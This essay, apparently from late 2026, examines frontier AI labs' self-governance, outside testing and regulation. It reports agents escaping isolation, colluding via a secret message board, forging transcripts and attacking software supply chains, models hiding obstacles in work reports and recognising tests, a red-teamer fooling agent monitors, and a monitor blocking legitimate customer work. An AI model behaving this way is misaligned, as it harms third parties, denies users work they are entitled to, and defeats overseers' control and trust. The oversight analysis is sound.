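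OpenAI hasn't said how much the delay cost in total. It says the delay set its research back greatly and that it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. If that estimate is right, monitoring would add about $20 million to a $100 million bill for running those models. The monitor also sometimes pauses or stops customers' legitimate work. These continuing burdens may test OpenAI's commitment more than a two-week pause did, because the company will be tempted every month to reduce them.

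The hardened systems soon failed. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that a model in an isolated environment had exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The company halted training of its most advanced systems for the second time in three months and said it would resume only after a permanent fix. Pausing again was the right response, and it shows that the August pause wasn't purely for appearances. It also suggests that OpenAI restarted its largest run before finding all the weaknesses.

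### One Astra cancelled, the next one released

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised limits and on telling users what work it had done (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day. It also reported that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

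Jain described a trade-off behind the result. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", but an agent trained not to give up may also be more likely to bypass a restriction. OpenAI had identified the same kind of persistence as one of the causes of the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier. Customers would have noticed the improvement immediately, but many would have discovered that the model was more likely to bypass restrictions only after it had done something they hadn't allowed.

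This makes the cancellation more impressive than the August delay. No capability threshold required OpenAI to cancel, since it had already released a model at Critical. The company gave up a product that was better in some respects, shortly before a developer conference where it might have presented it. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better flagship than they would have with an October launch. That was a noticeable but bearable loss for a company that had been releasing something every 12 or 13 days.

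It is less clear who made the decision. In her public statement explaining it, Jain didn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or say whether Altman had followed a recommendation or acted on his own. She also didn't say whether OpenAI would keep using the model internally. She said the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships to users. After the break-in, OpenAI would need a good explanation for setting a lower bar for internal use.

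It is hard to tell how GPT-6.2 Astra differs from the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because the safety summary in the new system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra instead. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have reversed most of the decline.

GPT-6.2 Astra was still more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. For example, if someone asked it to move a customer database and it couldn't copy one of the tables, it would be more likely to report that the job had gone well without mentioning the missing table. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. OpenAI tests for this behavior, which it calls "blocker deception". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)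 and the October card for two smaller models each have a section on it, so OpenAI knew about the fault and accepted it.

There may be an innocent explanation. The fault may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have cancelled that model mainly because it exceeded its limits. But OpenAI has not said what score would have met its standard, so readers can't rule out that the standard changed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so interprets similar scores as a sign of decline.

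### Anthropic: restrict first, then slow down

Anthropic has restricted its models more often than it has cancelled them. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. For about two months, the company did not put its strongest model on general sale. The delay let some of the people who defend important software use the model before potential attackers got anything comparable.

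This approach reduces misuse by customers but does little about what a model might do during testing. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). That was a bold claim, since news that Claude models had hacked three companies had come out less than three weeks earlier, and guardrails can't prevent much in tests run without them.

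By the end of November, Anthropic had changed course. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three measures, which apply to different stages of a model's life:

- **Training:** Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued.
- **Internal use:** As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.
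- **Release:** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this. If so, it is a better sign than a pause after an accident, because the company acted on a forecast of danger before suffering any public embarrassment.

The measures on training and internal use also address the problem that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The release pause can't do this because Anthropic can still use the unreleased model for other internal work during the pause, with its own staff and systems bearing the risk.

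The 14-day wait before Anthropic's researchers can use a new model for capability research slows them only slightly. If the new model lets them work 20% faster than the old one, the work they do with the old model during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days of progress. In return, alignment staff get two weeks to look for problems before the model starts helping to design its successor, which seems worthwhile if there are enough of them to use the time. Under OpenAI's rule for Astra models, a failed alignment test can block internal use for as long as it takes to fix the problem. A fixed wait is simpler and leaves less room for argument, but it ends on day 14 even if testing is unfinished.

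The release pause had little effect on Anthropic at first, because Fable 5.2 had come out only three weeks earlier. At the pace of its previous releases, the next flagship would not have been due until mid-January. If the filters aren't ready by February and a competitor is selling a better model, keeping the promise will start to harm Anthropic's business.

Delaying pretraining has a more immediate downside, but only a modest effect on the wider danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay. Gan's model would also suggest a small effect, since rivals keep working when one company slows down. Anthropic's smaller projects also continue during the delay, and what its researchers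 learn from them will speed up the pretraining run when it starts.

The estimate relies on the forecasters' assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up its own development, so the exact number of days could easily be wrong. It also covers only how the delay affects timing. If Anthropic spends the six weeks closing a security hole through which someone could have stolen the model, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. A critic can reasonably say that the delay barely slows the race, but would need evidence about the security and alignment work itself to show that the delay was pointless.

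### What a stopped release proves

Since the start of 2026, frontier developers have given up something important to follow their own rules, which sceptics could previously say had never happened. OpenAI held up its largest training run, delayed a flagship model and cancelled that model's successor. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. These decisions fit the theory of self-governance, which predicts that companies will sometimes do such things even when it hurts their business.

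The prediction also required that no outsider was forcing them, which is harder to judge. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while it faced lawsuits and official inquiries over earlier incidents. A bad accident with a model that had failed its safety tests would have been very hard to defend in court. On the other hand, President Trump had been pushing back against slowing AI development and was due to meet AI executives the day after the cancellation. Nobody ordered OpenAI to cancel the launch, but it had more reason than usual to be careful that September.

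The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders see some of the releases a company stopped but not how close the others came to being stopped. Suppose two companies each consider releasing 20 models in a year. At the careful company, two models fall below its safety standard, and it cancels both. At the careless one, ten fall below the same standard, and it cancels only the two worst. Both companies cancelled two releases, but the careless one also released eight models that it should have held back.

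For OpenAI, the public record from September to mid-November contains one cancellation and seven releases or updates with a safety document, a stop rate of one in eight. The record doesn't show whether the other seven passed easily, which would be reassuring, or whether staff objected to several of them, which would be worrying. GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out obstacles shows that a model can pass with a known fault, which is sometimes reasonable because no model is perfect.

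Companies may also do more safety work than the public record shows. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Companies have little reason to publicise a failed product, so they may have dropped other models without telling anyone. News coverage would also give more credit to a safety team that catches faults at the last minute than to one that fixes them early, because early fixes would rarely be reported.

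The most pressing question is whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company could easily answer it by publishing the two models' alignment scores side by side. Judging its decisions more generally would require a list of every model it had considered, including those meant only for internal use, with the test results, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the final decision for each. OpenAI might have good reasons not to publish such a list, since competitors could learn from it what the company was working on, but it could still show the list to an outside reviewer in confidence.

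## Outside tests: what companies cannot learn or prove alone

Outsiders have examined some of the frontier developers' confidential records. In 2026, they read transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, tried to fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, and reviewed an unredacted risk report. The companies invited them and set most of the terms, but the outsiders sometimes disagreed with the companies.

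### What a company can't find out by itself

Governments know more than any company about building nuclear weapons and about the hackers who work for hostile states. Hiring former officials only partly helps, because they can't tell uncleared colleagues what they know. In 2025, Anthropic worked around this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. The agency's experts wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's engineers to see, and the engineers used it to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. In early tests, the classifier distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. Anthropic could install this safeguard before a launch, but it has to trust the agency that the list covers the right dangers.

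Companies also know little about one another's accidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, tries to fix this. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. If one member reports a new jailbreak, the others can test their next models against it within days. But each company decides what to report, and has reasons to delay reporting an embarrassing accident.

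Testers who work with several companies can fill part of this gap. OpenAI reported that in tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key for the code-sharing site GitHub that another lab's agent had left in public. Neither lab could have learned from its own logs alone both where the key came from and who picked it up.

Users notice harms that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because people complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. After the complaints, it said that behaviour problems could block future launches.

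Companies can pay independent researchers to report flaws through bug bounties. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that would get its model to answer ten dangerous biology questions. A successful entry shows the company what to repair before its next launch, but an unclaimed prize may mean either that the model's safeguards are strong or that the people able to break them have better-paid work.

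The last gap is credibility. However careful its staff are, a company can't supply an independent check on its own claims.

### The terms of a test

Outside testers usually sign a contract before they begin, and it can restrict what they say afterwards. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5. That may well have been right, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher conclusion as easily.

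METR's partial answer is a statement at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. If a company insisted on hiding something important, METR could withhold that statement without revealing the secret. For an earlier report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material METR had removed, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist".

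The company chooses which version of the model outside testers receive. METR received an early snapshot of GPT-4.5 a week before its release, along with some of OpenAI's own test results. If METR had waited for the final version, it would have had even less time for testing.

The company and the outside testers also have to agree on whether to test with misuse filters on or off. Tests with the filters on show roughly what a customer can do, while tests with them off show what could happen if the filters failed or someone stole the weights. A result from one setting is little evidence about the other, so a reader told that "the model completed the attack" needs to know which setting was used.

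Testers most need access to a model's reasoning and activity logs when they want to know why the model did something. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

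Time and computing power limit what a tester can find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault appears once in a thousand runs, a tester has a 10% chance of catching it in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. An external tester with a few days and a small budget will therefore find common faults and miss most rare ones. A small budget can also make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed which tasks they could solve.

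Payment varies. Commercial testers charge for their work, while METR refuses fees but accepts free access to models.

### Four testers compared

AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has the broadest programme. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says it had studied more than 30 leading systems in two years, including their skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. AISI also tests companies' safeguards and internal monitors by attacking them. Because it is publicly funded, it depends less on the companies than a private tester does. It also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which knows a lot about state hackers.

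The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work. In 2025, it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. For a company, this is probably the best use of a government tester, because the finding was specific and the repair quick. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed US models.

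METR examines companies' controls as well as their models' abilities. Its June 2026 progress report describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors that watch the company's agents. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models, whose reasoning the company can read, would find it very hard to do the same. Anthropic learned both that its monitors were weak and that reading the model's reasoning made up for that weakness.

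Apollo Research specialises in testing AI models for scheming. In May 2025, it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model deceived people so readily. Anthropic released a later version in which it said it had fixed the main cause. Anthropic relied on its own tests to show that the problem was gone, and Apollo did not get to confirm the fix.

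| Tester | What it is | Main strength | How it depends on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government institute | Many kinds of test; contact with security agencies | Needs permission to test closed models before release |
| CAISI | US government centre | Security expertise; contact with other federal agencies | Needs permission to test closed models before release |
| METR | Non-profit | Long tasks, company monitors, reviews of risk reports | Free access and computing credits |
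| Apollo Research | Specialist research organisation | Deception and scheming | Invitations, sometimes for only a few days |

None of the four can veto a release. In April 2026, AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks and could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI had already released the model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

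### Astra: agreement on ability, disagreement on behaviour

Outside results largely supported what OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI later built Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers had planted no way in and had reviewed it for security weaknesses, but Astra and its successor both broke in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute turned off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance.

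AISI's test of Astra's behaviour, prompted by an accident in AISI's own testing, was less reassuring for OpenAI. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in late July the institute had been running hacking tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. The technical paper, in a passage Simon Willison quotes on his blog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Sol took two of them, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5.

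In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people install. It created a GitHub account and contacted the maintainer of a real open-source project, but the attack failed. OpenAI points out that AISI had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do with the internet, and AISI lists this as a possible cause.

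AISI then wanted to know how often models would do this, without risking another real attack. It tested Astra with a tool called Petri, in which other AI models simulate the entire outside world. Astra received a difficult hacking challenge and could send commands, open accounts or write to strangers, but every reply came from a model, and no command reached a real computer. AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says the testing took place before Astra's public release.

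GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It made up identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that Astra often reasoned about what the exercise allowed and then attacked targets outside it anyway.

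OpenAI had found the opposite in its own test, which was based on the Hugging Face break-in. Its launch page reported Astra's 0% result from that test and called Astra "our most aligned model". Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if Astra went too far 29.2% of the time in OpenAI's test, even ten clean runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. The two tests must have put the model in situations where it behaved differently.

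OpenAI built its test around a known incident, whereas AISI presented a related temptation in an unfamiliar form. A model can do well on a test of a familiar problem and still do badly when the problem takes a new form.

AISI's 29% figure has a weakness too. The institute thinks Astra may have made some of the attacks because it knew it was in a simulation, since a model that believes nobody can get hurt may be less careful. If, for example, Astra suspected a simulation in half of the runs and attacked in 45% of those, the rate in the other half would be about 13%. That is much lower than 29%, but no employer would accept an employee who attacked strangers' software on one in eight difficult assignments.

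AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. Customers who chose Astra in the first week could read OpenAI's 0% figure on the launch page but not the institute's full account. The delay matters because customers most need to know about a fault in a model's behaviour before they give the model access to anything important.

AISI also investigated the model behind its own accident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) closely examines the original transcript and describes 100 varied simulated scenarios that test whether a model will attack organisations unconnected with its task. This is a good way to follow up an accident, because a single transcript can show what went wrong but not how often it would happen again.

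### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face agents, which it published in August, was a different kind of work because the agents had already acted. The investigators had to reconstruct what had happened from records that OpenAI held. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of that process.

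METR and OpenAI agreed on 29 July that the investigation would answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data, and they spent six days there in all.

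The extra visits gave the investigators a more complete set of transcripts. At first, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had used the secret message board but shown none of those signs. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's address, a method that depended much less on the company's judgement about what was relevant. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

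OpenAI also gave them the contents of the board, more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and about 700 had joined the attack. In the transcripts, they found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none had done so.

Agents had forged some of the evidence by making transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These forgeries were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better ones. It also couldn't be sure that the board was complete, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy.

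Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens, reading 1,300 of them at 300 tokens a minute would take one person about 70 working years. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

Using Sol as an assistant was risky because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. In one case, it summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. In another, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out. Rechecking a sample with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution, although different models can share blind spots.

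The biggest gaps came from the investigation's terms. The investigators could not use the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using it. They therefore couldn't rerun it with different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used secret message boards during training since May and continued to break into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

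OpenAI published its own report on the same day and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident. METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but no independent confirmation of OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the problem.

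OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text. The private version contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy. It also shows that a company can influence an investigator without asking for anything.

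I still count this as a success for outside investigation. Three people with six days produced a detailed account that an outsider could not have written from public sources, and OpenAI gave them better data when they complained.

### When a reviewer disagrees with Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. This takes less work than testing a model, since the reviewer mainly checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion.

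In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. A calculation missing from the plans for a bridge doesn't show that the bridge will fall. But a risk report is meant to give good reasons for confidence, and one that gives none doesn't serve its main purpose, even if the model is harmless.

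Two other reviews were more favorable. In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to withhold, so the reviewers could judge whether the cuts were fair. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

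METR relies on Anthropic for access but has published a negative verdict as well as favourable ones, which is some evidence that it can remain independent. Anthropic also deserves credit, because it could have stopped inviting METR after the first criticism. METR returned in October to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

However, the reviews had little chance of affecting a release. When METR (2026) published its criticism of the research section on 8 May, Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, and Anthropic had already given selected organisations the stronger Mythos Preview. The reviews did change the sabotage report, which Anthropic revised while METR was examining it, and METR wrote a second review of the new version. A better argument helps the next release if the next model is similar, but helps less if that model is much more capable.

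Anthropic's Trust can order such a review itself. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not yet done so as of August, and he wanted one next time "at minimum". The power may encourage care even when unused, but it produces no information until the Trust orders a review.

### Invitations, small staffs and shared money

A company that dislikes a tester's findings can, without breaking a rule, invite someone else next time, offer fewer days or hand over an earlier version of the model. Whatever the reason for it, OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact there, shows that a tester can also lose the employee who knows where the data is.

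Outside testers need no invitation to examine open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed models did four to seven months earlier. Testers therefore still need companies' permission to examine the latest abilities.

Testers also have too few people. METR sent two staff to investigate a break-in involving about 700 agents, in a year when it was also reviewing risk reports, testing new models and red-teaming monitors at two companies. The same experts also advise governments, since METR helps the European AI Office and works with AISI. If three developers release models within ten days, as they did in November, a tester may have to choose which model to examine properly.

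METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it uses access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The Hugging Face investigation would have been impossible without $400,000 in credits or something similar. A foundation or a government could pay for the computing, but OpenAI would still decide whether the investigators could see the transcripts.

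People also move between the companies and the outside testers. AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. There are few other places to learn how a frontier developer works, so a rule against hiring former employees would leave testers with less expertise. A rule that former employees can't assess their old team for a year or two would reduce that expertise much less.

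### When the model notices

Outside testers have no special protection against a model that recognises a test, and they may be worse off than the company because they know less about the model's training. In February 2026, Apollo looked at early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which often remarked that they were being tested. Because of this, Apollo did not think it could learn much without far more experiments. It gave no formal assessment, which left Anthropic with one fewer outside opinion.

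In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that special training had cut the rate at which the model o3 acted covertly in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

It is hard to hide from a model that it is being tested. UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to conceal the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows it is at AISI has good reason to suspect an evaluation.

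Real internet access would make a test more convincing, but AISI's July accident shows that it is dangerous. Testers can also look for faults in records of real work, where the model had fewer cues suggesting a test. Only the developer has those records, so testers again need its permission.

### Proposals for independent audits

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies log every serious case of agents misbehaving and study the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wants these studies to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would run the investigations or at least review them. METR's August investigation covered the agents' reasoning but not their training, so it met only part of that standard.

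A log would also show how many cases never become public. An auditor with full access to it might report that a company had 40 serious incidents and published six, even if the details stayed secret.

Under other proposals, outside auditors would examine the whole company. The White House accord includes an external auditor as one of four layers of control. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, founded a non-profit in 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier developers. He and his colleagues want to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The grades range from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. METR's six days at OpenAI would rank near the bottom of this scale, however good the work was, because OpenAI supplied the records.

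If a developer chooses who audits the company, an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent board could assign the auditors. An auditor's findings would then have less effect on whether it is hired again, though a handful of companies would still be paying for the whole profession.

Companies have good reason to worry about security, because an auditor with access to weights, training records or a version without safeguards gives a thief another target. AISI's accident also shows that a capable, well-meaning tester can let a dangerous model loose on the internet. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests and says that work remains. OpenAI also has trade secrets to protect, so METR's public report omits some details of how the internal model was trained.

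Working on the company's premises partly solves this problem, because an investigator can read the transcripts without them leaving OpenAI. But someone still has to supply the data, answer questions and check the final text for secrets. METR spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were trying to understand the break-in themselves at the time.

Delay is a stronger objection to some audits than to others. METR's investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication. If every flagship model had to wait that long after its final version was ready, a ten-week release cycle would become 14 weeks. A company whose rivals did not wait would lose customers, though some people would consider the slower pace an advantage.

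An auditor can check the company's controls and records at any time. Only the tests of the new model have to fit into the period before launch, and those could start on a snapshot and finish with a shorter check of the final version. This would require the company to give the auditor permanent access instead of a new invitation each time.

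## Law: what authorities can require, inspect and stop

METR needed OpenAI's permission to read the agents' transcripts, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model sold in the European Union and fine a developer that refuses. US states have weaker powers than the Commission, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

| Law | Who may demand information? | Who may inspect a model? | Who may stop a release? | What can a breach cost? |
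|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but companies don't need its approval to launch | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services receives set reports but has no general power to demand documents | Nobody | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
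| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives set reports | Nobody | Nobody | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Three federal proposals, none of them law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, as part of its evaluations | The same regulator | The government could block dangerous models | Nothing yet. One proposal would make developers liable for what their models do to third parties |

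### How the Commission could withdraw a model

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models, whose failures could harm people on a large scale. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, to reduce the risks they find, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft.

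Suppose a company launches such a model, and outside researchers find that it often attacks strangers' software. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can send it a formal alert by a simple majority vote, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 91, the Commission could demand the company's test records. If these weren't enough, the AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary.

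If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission could ask the company under Article 93 to add safeguards. It could also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores one. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

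All of this normally happens after the launch. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) explains how developers can meet their duties, and most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Under the code, they send the AI Office a full safety report by launch day. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Those three weeks are longer than the average gap between Google's Gemini 4 launches, so a full report could arrive after the model's successor has launched.

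The code also leaves the central judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers have to set their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them just before a launch. This would address the problem with GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI specified what would count as good enough safeguards while it was preparing the release. A company can still update its framework, but it has to explain the change and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

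The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those aren't enough. This suits a field in which officials and companies are still learning what a good test looks like. It also means the public may not hear about a disagreement until it has gone on for months.

### California and New York: keep your own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

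The duty to follow the framework matters most for self-governance. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety rules risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit from someone it had misled. In California it now also risks a penalty. But the company still writes the rules, and the law gives it a reason to make them vague. A promise to test "when appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to finish testing within three months. Anthropic gave up its firmest promise in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. It gave a different reason, and the timing doesn't show that the law was the cause.

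The penalty is also small. The maximum for one violation is less than two years' pay at the top salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. The attorney general could claim for several violations at once, and a company could lose customers if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules. But the fine alone would give a company little reason to delay a flagship model by a week.

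The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

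### Three proposals in Washington

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major AI proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI was already backing FRONTIER in September, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
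- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

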